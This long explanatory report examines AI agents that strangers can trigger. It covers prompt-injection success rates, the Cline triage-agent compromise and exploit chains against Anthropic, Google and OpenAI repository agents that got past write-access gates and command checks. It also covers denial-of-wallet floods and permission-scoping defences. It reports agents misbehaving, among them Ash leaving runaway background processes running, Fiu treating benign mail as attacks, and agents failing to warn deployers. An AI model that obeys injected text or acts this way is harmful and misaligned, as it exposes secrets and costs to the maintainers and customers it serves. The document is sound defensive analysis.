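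Progress hasn't been entirely steady. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of tests, GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent. Companies have released newer models since these studies, so the figures are somewhat out of date.

### From test rates to a real mailbox

Test results vary with what the attacker can do and what starts the agent, as well as with the model.

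| Test | What starts the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, emails on OpenClaw | The user, in a long conversation | 45–75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, emails | The user, by asking it to check the mail | 2–20% |
| Zhao and colleagues, group chat | The attacker, by mentioning it | 100% |
| Li and colleagues, same-session attacks | The user, by giving it a task | 17–23% |
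| He and colleagues, conversations | The attacker's messages | 7–35% |

An incoming email starts the shop's agent, but the email itself didn't start the agent in any of the email tests. This difference probably affects when an attack takes effect and whether anyone is watching more than it affects whether the attack works on the model. The shop's owner is asleep, whereas a user who has just asked for a summary of five emails might notice an odd reply.

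The percentages are also shares of attacks, not of all messages. Most people who write to a shop want a refund or a delivery date, and these tests don't measure how many strangers attempt an attack. Real attacks do happen, and Wei and colleagues cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks of one carried out through web pages in December 2025.

Most of the test agents could also do a lot of damage, because they had access to private files, wallets, a command line and the like. A model that is just as easy to fool would do much less harm at the shop, where it could pay out money only through a tool capped at 50 dollars.

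A low success rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. One of the 50 emails in Zhao and colleagues' test worked on Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker who sent all 50 would have succeeded. Attackers can also revise messages that fail. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested attacks in web pages rather than emails, reports that fixed attacks succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks. When the researchers could revise each attack up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven models, and to 95 percent against the least resistant. An attacker emailing the shop couldn't test each version as easily, but would at least get a reply to every email.

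## Outside contributors who set off agents in public code repositories

An agent in a public code repository is easier for an attacker to study than the shop's email agent, whose instructions an attacker has to guess from its replies. The file that sets up the repository agent is usually public, including its instructions, its tools and the events that start it. Anyone can also copy the whole project and practice on the copy.

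Open-source projects are the clearest case of strangers starting agents, because they invite strangers to take part. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug by opening an issue, or propose a code change in a pull request. Either one can start a workflow, a set of automated jobs that GitHub runs for the project. Some of these jobs have access to the project's secrets, meaning the passwords and keys needed to change the code, publish a new version or use a paid AI model.

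The danger is older than AI agents. GitHub (2023) told maintainers to treat a workflow like "any program potentially started by an external user" and to distrust any user input. The main worry at the time was a workflow that pasted an issue's title into a command, because a carefully written title could run as code. An agent that can run commands creates the same danger without the pasting, because the model may read the title and write the command itself.

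### Which events a stranger can cause

According to *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a guide for maintainers, the most important security question about a workflow is whether an outsider can trigger it and what access it then gets. Both depend on the event that starts the workflow. GitHub gives every job a token, which works as a temporary password for the repository, and maintainers can add other secrets. The table combines that guide with *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for its own contributors.

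| Event | Who can cause it | What the job can normally use |
|---|---|---|
| New code goes into the project (`push`) | People with write access | Secrets and a token that can change the repository |
| Someone proposes a change from their own copy of the project (`pull_request`) | Anyone | A token that can only read, and no secrets |
| The same proposal, with the project's own workflow file (`pull_request_target`) | Anyone | Secrets and a token that can change the repository |
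| Someone opens an issue or comments on one (`issues`, `issue_comment`) | Anyone | Secrets and a token that can change the repository |
| Another workflow starts or finishes (`workflow_run`) | Indirectly, whoever set off the other workflow | Secrets and a token that can change the repository |

Write access is permission to change the repository's contents, and normally only maintainers have it. Maintainers can give a job's token fewer permissions than the table shows, as GitHub recommends.

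A stranger who opens an ordinary pull request decides when the job it triggers runs and can rewrite what that job does, because GitHub runs the workflow file as it would look after the proposed change. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is why such jobs get a read-only token and no secrets, which leaves the stranger with almost no authority to misuse.

Some maintainers switch to `pull_request_target` because their tests fail without the secrets. GitHub then takes the workflow file from the project's main branch and gives the job full access, which is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code. If a maintainer adds a step that fetches and runs the stranger's code, that code gets the secrets. Programmers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub blames it for several attacks that reached users of widely trusted software.

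GitHub has begun to close this route. *GitHub Updates actions/checkout to Block Common Pwn Request Attack Patterns* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the standard tool for fetching code has blocked the most common versions of the mistake since June 18, 2026. GitHub also scheduled a default block on `pull_request_target` for December 2, 2026, in public repositories that hadn't set their own policy. That block doesn't apply to issues and comments, which strangers used to start most of the agents described below.

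For issues and comments, *Triggers and Privilege* tells maintainers never to run an outsider's code in a job with full access, though sorting and labeling issues is fine. This rule works for an ordinary script, which can do only what its programmer wrote, but less well for an agent with a command line, because a sentence in an issue can lead the model to run a command that no programmer wrote.

### The write-access gate and its exception

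Claude Code Action, the software in CodeAnt's test, guards against this by letting only people with write access start the agent by default. This restriction makes sense because, according to GitHub's *Secure use reference*, anyone with write access can already read all the secrets in the repository. They would therefore learn nothing new by tricking the agent into revealing them.

Requiring write access to start a triage agent defeats its purpose, because the reports it sorts come mostly from people without that access. If a maintainer had to start the agent for each one, it would save little work.

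Anthropic's `allowed_non_write_users` setting lets named people, or everyone if it is set to an asterisk, trigger the agent without write access. Anthropic calls this "a significant security risk" in its documentation and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labeling issues. In January 2026, a programmer drafted a change that would have required projects to confirm that they understood the risk before giving everyone access. The draft still described triage as an intentional use of the setting.

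### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source AI tool that writes code inside programmers' editors and has more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent that ran whenever somebody opened an issue. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes what followed.

The maintainers had sensibly restricted the job's GitHub token, so the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key for the Claude model. But they had also let anyone start the agent and given it tools for running commands and editing files. The workflow put each issue's title straight into the agent's instructions, much as Microsoft's order-desk exercise does with the supplier's email.

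To test this, adnanthekhan made a copy of the repository and used a personal key for the model. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in the issue's title that caused outside code to run. The triage job couldn't publish anything, but it shared a cache with the job that released an experimental version of Cline each night. GitHub keeps files in this cache so that later jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker who altered those files could get code into the nightly job, whose publishing credentials also worked for Cline's regular releases.

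| Step | Timing | Content | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage agent reads an issue and runs outside code | The outsider | Cline's task, the outsider's title | Cline's triage job |
| The outside code alters the cache | The outsider | The outsider | Cline's triage job |
| The nightly job loads the altered files and leaks the publishing credentials | Cline, through a schedule | Cline's task, the outsider's files | Cline's release job |
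| Someone publishes an altered version | The outsider | The outsider | Cline's publishing credentials |
| A programmer installs it | The programmer | Cline's program, the outsider's addition | The programmer, on their own computer |

The model takes part only in the first step of the attack. Each later step uses an older technique and somebody else's authority. The outsider can start the triage agent at any hour but has to wait for the nightly job, which Cline's schedule starts at about 2 a.m. UTC. Cline had given the triage job and the release job separate permissions, but a shared cache connected the two jobs. On GitHub, any workflow can use the cache, even if its author never mentions caching.

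On January 1, 2026, the researcher adnanthekhan reported the problem to Cline through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. The researcher tried to reach the company three more times, including by direct message to its chief executive, and received a ticket number. The researcher published the finding on February 9, and Cline removed the triage workflow the same day.

Someone else may have found the vulnerability by then. Cline's nightly release job had failed several times between January 31 and February 3, and the failures suggested that someone had altered the cache, perhaps with a tool adnanthekhan had published. On February 10, an anonymous emailer claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline. The next day, Cline told adnanthekhan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and had found no unauthorized releases since December 21.

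Cline had deleted the wrong token. On February 17, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It differed from the previous version only by an added step that installed OpenClaw, the agent software in the experiments described earlier. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked the altered one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after it had appeared. The usual figure for downloads in that time is about 4,000.

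OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was small compared with what the token allowed. Whoever had the token could instead have published an update that stole passwords from every computer it was installed on.

It isn't certain that the attack began with the triage agent. Cline confirmed that someone used the exposed token, but nobody has published proof of how they got it. The failures in the nightly job fit the route that adnanthekhan had worked out. The researcher calls the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but doesn't rule out another.

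If that was the route, an outsider started the triage run, but the nightly run that leaked the credentials started on Cline's schedule. Anyone who investigated the nightly run by its trigger alone would have traced it only to Cline.

### Any bot could pass

Cline's maintainers had allowed outside contributors to set off their agent. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), of the security company GMO Flatt Security, describes how outsiders could also do this in projects that had not allowed it.

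The gate checked whether the account that caused the event had write access, but it skipped this check for GitHub Apps, the automated accounts that programs use on GitHub. Anyone can create an App, and an App can open issues in any public repository, even if nobody has installed it there. A stranger whom the gate would have stopped could therefore create an App and have it open the issue. The exemption had seemed reasonable because a repository's administrators normally choose which Apps to install.

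The vulnerability was in one of the software's two modes. When someone starts the agent by mentioning Claude in a discussion, a second check confirms that the account belongs to a human. That check was missing when a workflow started the agent with fixed instructions, as in automatic triage. Anthropic used this mode in its own repositories, including the one that contains Claude Code Action. An attacker who took over that repository could have spread malicious code to every project that used the software.

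RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by applying the human check in both modes.

The second finding was about a setting that worked as designed. Anthropic had published an example workflow for issue triage that used the setting to let anyone trigger the agent. According to a comment next to the setting, triage required it if people without write access were to create issues. Many projects copied the example.

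The example followed Anthropic's advice to limit permissions, but RyotaK argues that its permissions were still too broad. A job that can label issues can also edit or delete issues that other people wrote. The job also needs a key for the Claude model, and that key is worth stealing. By default, the software published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, so a stranger who got the agent to include a secret in the summary could read it there.

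A stranger could also use the triage agent to reach a more powerful one. Many projects had a second workflow, in which a maintainer could ask Claude to work on the code. RyotaK showed that a stranger could obtain the triage job's token, wait for a trusted person to open an issue asking for Claude's help, and rewrite the issue before the second agent read it. The run would pass the gate because a trusted person had started it. That person chose when the agent ran and seemed to have written the issue, but the agent read the stranger's words and had permission to change the code.

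Anthropic responded by making the software ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. CodeAnt later found a way around this cutoff. Anthropic also turned off the public summary by default and kept secrets out of programs the agent starts. Further fixes and bypasses followed until April. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800.

Projects can still switch on the setting that lets anyone set off the agent. RyotaK advises against this even for agents with few permissions, having reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. In the same month, Microsoft researchers found that Claude Code Action could expose a workflow's secrets while reading outsiders' material.

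### Three companies' own repositories

Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested the coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in each company's own public repository. He presented the attacks in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. A young company's haste might explain the Cline case, but it is a less plausible explanation for the companies that make the agents. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the agents ran on default settings, so the companies couldn't blame their users.

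Meged broke into Anthropic's agent three times, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on his talk. Because nobody was there to approve each command, Anthropic had approved some in advance and written 23 checks to catch dangerous versions of them. Meged found a version of an approved command that passed all 23 checks but still started another program.

Anthropic then removed most of the agent's commands. But the software still approved more than 40 commands for reading files, and confined only those on a separate, shorter list to the project's folder. Meged used an unconfined command to read files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic at first replied that it had never meant the restriction as a security barrier. Meged then used the same flaw to read secrets and got them out through the public summary of the agent's work. Anthropic stopped secrets from getting out through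 the summary but didn't fix the flaw. In the third attack, Meged could therefore still read the secrets, and got them out through a website that the software let the agent visit without asking permission.

It is unclear from the notes and the press reports how an outsider's mention of Claude got past the write-access check in the first attack. According to both, though, text in an issue could expose Anthropic's secrets in that workflow.

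Google's agent, Gemini CLI, triaged every new issue in its own repository, no matter who opened it, and approved all of its own tool calls. Google had removed the secrets from the agent's process, but the agent could still read them in the process that had started it. Google also had a list of permitted commands, but the software checked it when loading the tools rather than when the agent used them. An outsider who opened one issue could gain write access to a project that more than 100,000 GitHub users had bookmarked.

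Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Google gave this a severity of 10, the highest possible. In May, Lisichkin's *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026) had described an attack on the same repository that had the same score and, like Meged's, needed only a public issue. Google's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), warned users in April that the fix might break their workflows. In August, Lisichkin's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (2026) described using a public issue to gain access to one of the project's accounts on Google's cloud service.

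OpenAI's workflow was the most carefully designed of the three. It ran the Codex agent in two passes to find duplicate issues. The first pass classified the stranger's text without any tools. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and only the second pass had a token, which it used to apply the label.

But both passes worked in the same folder, and Codex starts every run by reading a file of standing instructions from that folder. Meged got the first pass to write that file. The classification was valid, so the check let it through, and the second pass then followed Meged's instructions as if they were OpenAI's. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate folders.

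Meged sees the same fault in all three. One part of the software marks something as safe, and another part later relies on that mark while doing something more powerful. The pattern also fits the bot accounts that RyotaK used, which passed the gate because of their account type.

The study can't show how common such faults are, because Meged chose the three repositories based on who owned them. All three companies have fixed the faults Meged reported, but Underhill warns that other organizations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

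### Bad configuration or a bad arrangement?

These cases may be ordinary configuration errors that careful maintainers can avoid, or they may result from letting strangers start privileged work, in which case we should expect more of them however careful people are.

The Cline case strongly supports the first reading. Anthropic's documentation had warned about the setting, and a triage agent has no need to run commands or edit files. The security company Aikido had already published the pattern, which it had found in real workflows, and adnanthekhan recognized it in Cline's. The researcher advised Cline to give the triage agent only tools for reading, keep the cache out of release jobs, and publish nightly versions under a separate identity. Any one of these changes would have broken the attack chain, as would deleting the right token.

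Such attacks also happen without agents. Apache's guide describes one in March 2025 that affected more than 23,000 repositories after attackers obtained a single access token.

The first reading, configuration error, therefore explains why Cline was harmed when other projects with triage agents weren't, and why the harm could have been so large. It doesn't explain as well why so many people made the same kind of error, including the agents' makers in their own repositories. Anthropic made it in an example for others to copy, and OpenAI made it in a workflow designed to keep strangers' text away from the token.

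A vulnerability can also be mislabeled as a configuration issue. In February 2026, Tenable (2026), another security company, reported that Claude Code Action would load a settings file from an outsider's pull request and run commands from it without approval. An automated reviewer first classified this as a configuration issue, not a vulnerability. Tenable disagreed, and a later version of the software fixed the problem.

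The second reading explains the repetition. Every agent contains many decisions about what is safe, and some will be wrong. A mistake may go unnoticed for years and do no harm if only maintainers can start the agent, and only on their own material. Once the agent is open to the public, anyone with a GitHub account can try to exploit its mistakes at any hour, as often as they like. The maintainers may not be watching, since they set up the agent to save themselves work.

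As it stands, the second reading overstates how much of the trouble comes from strangers' control over timing. Strangers often start jobs on GitHub by opening ordinary pull requests, and those jobs run the strangers' own code. This is fairly safe because the jobs have nothing worth stealing. So the trouble must come from a job's privileges as well as from strangers' ability to start it.

A stranger can exploit an agent without starting it. In Tenable's case, a maintainer started the agent with a comment on the pull request, and the outsider supplied only the file. In RyotaK's case, a maintainer also starts the agent, and the attacker rewrites the issue after the maintainer has opened it. Even a perfect gate on who can start the agent would have stopped neither attack, because both depended on a stranger's content reaching an agent that had the project's authority. An attacker who can also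 start the agent doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to do it.

The two readings are best treated as answers to different questions. The arrangement explains why a stranger is likely to find and exploit any mistake, and the configuration explains what the mistake is and how much damage it can do. A project that removes privileges changes both, because a run with little authority is hardly privileged work.

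A triage agent can't work without access to a paid model and somebody's permission to apply labels. A very cautious project could let the model only choose from a fixed list of labels, and have ordinary code apply the choice. OpenAI's workflow came close to this and failed because of a shared folder, which suggests that the design is sound but easy to get wrong. Another approach is to limit what the agent reads according to who wrote it, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows can.

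Cline removed its automated workflows for issues and pull requests and told adnanthekhan that any replacement would have stricter limits on its privileges. A project can also keep the agent and have a maintainer start it by labeling an issue after reading it. Strangers then no longer decide when the agent runs, but the maintainer has to go back to reading every report.

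## Message volume as control over workload and spending

The attacks on repository agents worked because part of the system made a mistake. But even when an agent makes no mistakes, a stranger can add to its workload and the deployer's bill by sending it messages, because a model has to read each message before rejecting it.

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, which in this context is a short word or a piece of a longer one, not a password like GitHub's tokens. For an agent that runs once per message, the bill is roughly:

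spending = number of messages × tokens per run × price per token

The deployer chooses the model and therefore the price per token. Both the deployer and the senders affect the number of tokens per run, since the deployer's instructions go to the model every time, and a sender can write a long message or ask for something that takes many steps to look up. The senders decide how many messages to send. An agent with a public address is a bit like a toll-free phone number, where callers decide when to call and the business pays.

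### Four thousand emails in three days

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge held in February 2026. Anyone could email Fiu, an agent running on OpenClaw, and try to get it to reveal secrets from a file it had access to. Within three days, 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails. The model fees came to about 200 dollars, or 5 cents an email.

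Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of instructions that told it not to reveal the file, change its own files, run code from emails or send data elsewhere. Crude attempts failed immediately, while fake support tickets and messages from supposed authorities came closer. By June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, at a cost of 500 dollars, and none had obtained the secrets, according to the software developer Willison (2026). He warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed.

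Fiu also had some advantages over an ordinary support agent. It read its mail in batches, and a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a subtle attack is easier to spot among twenty clumsy ones that ask for the same file. Fiu was instructed not to send replies without approval, so most attackers learned nothing from their failures. It was originally meant to answer everyone, but the traffic made that too expensive.

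The senders failed to get the secrets but changed how the agent, Fiu, worked. Its deployer cut the inbox checks from every hour to every three hours to save money, according to the challenge's page, hackmyclaw (2026). Google suspended the mail account, and it took three days to get it back. Irarrázaval attributes the suspension to the thousands of emails combined with the agent's rapid requests to the mail service. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails because they looked similar to earlier ones, and it needed several restarts.

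The skipping would worry a business most. Someone who followed the public log reported on Hacker News that Fiu had started to classify almost all its mail as attacks, including messages it would probably have filed as friendly greetings earlier. When one person sent a screenshot of the project's success, Fiu replied that congratulations could be a way to build rapport before asking for secrets. A few hundred fake complaints might similarly make the shop's agent suspicious of a real one, if it keeps notes or history between emails.

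### What a flood costs each side

Five cents is a lot for reading one email. At an assumed price of 5 dollars per million tokens, it would buy 10,000 tokens, while a short email contains a few hundred. Much of the rest probably went to the agent's instructions and user profile, which OpenClaw gives the model again on every turn, according to Shapira and colleagues. A one-line email can therefore cost nearly as much as a long one.

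Sending an email costs almost nothing, even through a paid service. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) studied 24 attacks in which someone signed a victim's address up for many newsletters and online accounts. The average attack delivered 1,957 emails, at 1,516 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten an hour. Criminals sell these attacks for as little as $1 per 1,000 emails, although only 21 to 24 percent of the emails reached the inbox in the researchers' own trials.

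Mail providers limit how many emails an account can receive. Google allows a Gmail account at most 60 a minute, 3,600 an hour and 86,400 a day, and suspends accounts that reach a limit. The table shows what an agent's reading would cost at different volumes, at Fiu's 5 cents per email, assuming the shop normally gets six emails an hour.

| Emails | Number | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's normal day | 144 | $7.20 |
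| An average sign-up flood | 1,957 | $98 |
| Fiu's first three days | 4,000 | $200 |
| Gmail's daily maximum | 86,400 | $4,320 |

Handling a flood of unwanted emails doesn't cost much more with an agent than with a person. Payer and Wüest estimate that cleaning up after 1,000 unwanted emails takes a person 113 minutes, which costs about 38 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. An agent at Fiu's rate would cost 50 dollars for the same number.

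An agent that starts with every email can't stop reading when 1,000 newsletters arrive, as a person could. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who addressed it. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or stop its own processing, and that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail without a mute function.

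### One request, nine days of work

A stranger can sometimes drive up an agent's workload without sending thousands of messages. Shapira and colleagues also tested whether someone with no authority over an agent could get it stuck in an endless loop. The idea came from a false alarm in which two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly. Their deployer panicked and took one down, but later it turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

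The researchers then tried four ways to create a real loop. First, one of them asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash sensibly stopped after about three minutes. Second, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and watch that same file for changes. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources, but it left both programs running and offered to build a bigger version.

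In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two copies. It recognized its mistake after about six minutes.

The fourth attempt worked. The researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

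At the price assumed above, 60,000 tokens cost 30 cents, the same as six emails to Fiu. The loop was only a financial nuisance, but longer messages or a faster exchange could have made it much more expensive. It also shows that the cost of a single request has no natural limit. The background programs, meanwhile, take up the deployer's machine until someone finds them and shuts them down.

In another case, a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent about ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes, until the deployer confirmed that the mail server could take no more. Neither agent had warned the deployer about the growing storage burden. The agents created the memory files, but the attachments would have filled such a small mail server even without an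 agent, so that part of the case shows little about agents.

### When messages arrive faster than the agent can answer

A flood also affects everyone else who writes to the agent. Suppose the shop's agent handles one email at a time, oldest first, and spends two minutes on each, so it can answer 30 an hour. If six customers write each hour, the queue is rarely long.

If somebody sends 90 extra emails an hour for four hours, the agent receives 96 an hour but finishes only 30. The backlog grows by 66 an hour and reaches 264 when the extra emails stop. A customer who writes then waits almost nine hours. Because new customers keep sending 6 emails an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 24 an hour and takes another 11 hours to clear, so the disruption lasts 15 hours in total.

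The same person could have sent 20 extra emails an hour without much effect on customers, because the total of 26 would still be within the agent's capacity. Unwanted messages mainly cost the owner money until the total exceeds that capacity, at which point they also make other people wait longer.

The owner can change the order in which the agent answers emails, but some customers will still have to wait. Answering the newest email first would help customers who write after the flood, but those who wrote during it would wait longer. The owner could remove the queue by running enough copies of the agent at once. The shop would then pay to read all 384 emails as they came in, about 19 dollars for the evening. A larger flood would cost more, so the owner's budget would limit how many emails the agent could read.

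### What happens when the budget runs out

Running up someone's bill in this way is known as "denial of wallet". FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists it in a catalogue of threats as *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. A spending cap is the obvious defense, but it turns the attack into an ordinary denial of service, because nobody can use the agent once the cap is reached.

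Suppose the shop's owner caps spending at 15 dollars a day, enough for 300 emails, or about twice the normal number. An average sign-up flood that starts just after midnight, when the budget resets, uses up the day's money in about 12 minutes. The owner loses only 15 dollars, but no customer gets an answer until the next midnight. If the flood's 1,957 emails arrive evenly throughout the day instead, the agent answers about 21 of the 144 customers before the day's budget runs out, assuming it picks emails regardless of sender.

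Microsoft enforces a cap of this kind on organizations that pay in advance for Copilot Studio. Once an organization has used 125 percent of its prepaid capacity, Microsoft disables its custom agents and rejects further attempts to start them, including by event triggers, though conversations already in progress can continue. Topedia's *Usage enforcement for Copilot Studio message packs* (2025) reports that people who try to chat with a disabled agent get an apology. A customer who had emailed the agent would probably get no reply.

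Microsoft now calls its units of usage Copilot Credits, and one prepaid pack covers 25,000 of them a month. If each run used ten credits, the agent could run 3,125 times before the cutoff. An average sign-up flood would reach that number in about two hours if it went on that long. The capacity is also pooled across the organization, so mail to one agent could shut down the others. Administrators can prevent this by setting monthly limits for individual agents. They can also arrange to pay for extra usage, which keeps the agents running at the organization's expense.

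A cap has to count spending as it happens. In May 2026, an agent that its deployer had sent to index a hobbyist computer network ran up a cloud bill of $6,531.30. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how people on the network tried to waste the agent's resources. But the agent had set up oversized servers on its deployer's account, which the shop's agent can't do. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers) reports that cloud bills lag about a day behind what agents spend. The whole episode took about 24 hours, so a cap based on the bill would have taken effect too late.

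### Older rules for automatic replies

Engineers dealt with a simpler version of these problems long before language models. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard known as RFC 3834, sets rules for out-of-office notices and other programs that answer email. Two such programs can keep answering each other forever. In a worse fault, called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", one message triggers several, each of which triggers several more.

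The first rule is that a program must not "blindly send a response for every message received". An automatic reply should have a line marking it as automatic in its header, the part of an email that mail software reads, and other programs shouldn't answer mail marked this way. Each reply should normally go to one address only. An out-of-office program shouldn't send the same notice to the same person again for several days, with a suggested default of seven.

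The shop could adopt the marking rule almost unchanged. Its agent would mark every reply, and ordinary code would check incoming mail for that mark before starting the model. This would keep two support agents from replying to each other endlessly. It would also shut out honest customers whose AI assistants write and correctly mark their complaints, unless the shop passed those emails to a person.

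The seven-day rule suits a support agent less well. An out-of-office notice is the same every time, but a customer's second email usually adds something, such as a photo of the cracked teapot. A limit on replies per conversation would suit the agent better.

Moore admits that the rules can't prevent every attack, since return addresses are easy to forge. The rules also cover only email, so they don't apply to Ash and Flux, who were talking on Discord. They deal mainly with when to reply, because having an old autoresponder read a message cost almost nothing. Fiu sent few replies and still cost 200 dollars in three days. With an agent, the deployer also has to decide which messages the model should read.

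### What limits cost honest senders

A limit per sender is the simplest way to decide which emails to read. Fiu's 1,600 senders wrote two or three emails each on average, so reading only one from each would have cut the bill from $200 to about $80. A limit would help much less against a sign-up flood, in which the emails come from many different companies. Payer and Wüest found that these emails also largely passed the standard checks on where an email comes from. A strict limit hurts honest people who need to write twice, like the customer who forgot the photo.

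Payer and Wüest recommend limiting how many emails an inbox accepts from new senders. That makes sense for the managers in their study, who mostly hear from people they know. But nearly all the shop's customers are new senders, so during a flood the limit would block their emails along with the newsletters.

A small, cheap model can filter emails before they reach the expensive one. If it costs a tenth of a cent per email and catches 90 percent of a flood, handling an average sign-up flood would cost about 12 dollars instead of 98. But if the filter wrongly discards 2 percent of legitimate mail, the shop would lose about three customers' emails every day, whether or not anyone was attacking it. The owner could reduce this loss by switching the filter on only when the volume is unusually high, or by having it set doubtful emails aside for a person to check.

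Limits on a single run, such as a maximum number of steps or tokens, protect against a message that sets the agent a very long task. tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) stresses that such a cap must stop the work, because one that only logs a warning lets the spending continue. A very wasteful process can still produce a good answer, so Zhou's *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) calls for monitoring the cost of the whole process, not just checking the final answer.

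A run limit doesn't restrict the number of runs. It wouldn't have stopped the exchange between Ash and Flux, in which each message prompted a new reply. A limit on replies per conversation could have. A run limit also wouldn't necessarily end what a run leaves behind, such as Ash's background programs, so the deployer would have to forbid those separately or give them an expiry time. The limit most affects honest customers with complicated problems. Someone with three broken items from two orders needs more steps than someone with one cracked teapot, and might get half an answer.

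Microsoft lets administrators block event triggers, which prevents strangers' messages from starting the agent. The policy stops builders from adding triggers, so it is better suited to planning ahead than to stopping a flood of messages in progress. It also makes every customer wait longer, and the shop loses the quick answers at night that it wanted the agent for.

A milder version is to check the mail on a schedule and read only a fixed number of emails each time. This limits spending and keeps the agent available, but when the emails exceed the limit, the system still needs a way to choose which ones the model reads.

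The shop could set aside part of its budget for people who have bought something. Ordinary code can check for a valid order number at almost no cost, so the owner might reserve 150 of the 300 daily emails for messages that contain one, with a small limit per order so that nobody can use up the reserve with a single purchase. The teapot customer would then probably get an answer even during a flood of messages. An email from someone who hasn't bought anything yet and only wants to know whether the teapot is dishwasher-safe could still go unanswered if newsletters used up the other 150.

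## Matching an agent's permissions to who sent the message

A valid order number could get a customer's email read during a flood of messages. The shop could also base the agent's permissions on who sent the message, so that a stranger's email starts a run with fewer permissions than the owner's. A reasonable rule is that a run may take only actions that the deployer allows, the sender is entitled to request, and the task requires.

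If D, S and T are the sets of actions that meet these three conditions, the run's permissions are D ∩ S ∩ T, the actions in all three sets. Each condition can only remove permissions.

### Four senders to one mailbox

Suppose the owner lets the shop's agent answer questions, send confirmation links, look up orders, read the breakage records and refund up to 50 dollars.

| Sender | Request | What the sender is entitled to | What the run may do |
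|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown address | 32 dollars for the teapot in a certain order | Public information about the shop | Explain the refund policy and send a link to the address on the order |
| Customer who has confirmed the order | The same | Anything concerning that order | Read the order and refund 32 dollars |
| Employee | The number of teapots that broke in November | Order and breakage records, and refunds | Read the breakage records |
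| Owner | A 70-dollar refund for an old friend | Anything | Read the order and explain that the refund is over the limit |

The unknown sender may well have bought the teapot, but anyone could have copied the order number from a discarded packing slip. The real customer can move to the second row by clicking the link, which takes a minute or two. The shop could also send every refund to the card that paid for the order, so an impostor would have little to gain.

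The employee is allowed to ask for refunds, but counting broken teapots doesn't require the refund tool, so the agent doesn't have it during this run. If the employee's email contained a hidden instruction to pay somebody, the agent couldn't use the tool to do so. The owner is entitled to do anything, but set the 50-dollar limit to apply to every email, including one that seems to come from the owner. To pay 70 dollars, the owner has to log in and do it personally.

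Software has to determine which tools a task needs before granting them, and it usually can't do that without reading the email. One solution is to have a model without tools sort the email into a category first. Ordinary code then gives a second model the tools for that category, minus any that the sender isn't entitled to use. A liar can still get an email into the wrong category, but can't get tools that the code withholds from that sender. If a model decided the sender's permissions, a persuasive email could get it to grant more.

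The rule becomes stricter when one run handles several people's messages. If the shop's agent reads forty emails together in a half-hourly check, any one of them could influence anything the run does, so the run should have only the permissions that all forty senders share. That would rule out nearly every refund. A shop that wants to match permissions to senders therefore needs a separate run for each sender.

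Few deployers set up these sender checks themselves. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 881 GitHub workflows with a path for outsiders' text to influence an agent. Only 56, or 6.4 percent, had an effective guard in the workflow itself, while 335 were protected by one in the ready-made agent software they used. The study recommends that developers of such software build in write-permission checks and lists of allowed callers, and require projects to opt in before people without write access can start the agent.

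### What a verified email address proves

The shop can sort senders only if it knows who they are. Mail providers use three standard checks on where an email came from.

- With SPF, a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the email came from one of them.
- With DKIM, the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature. The receiver uses the domain's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed parts.
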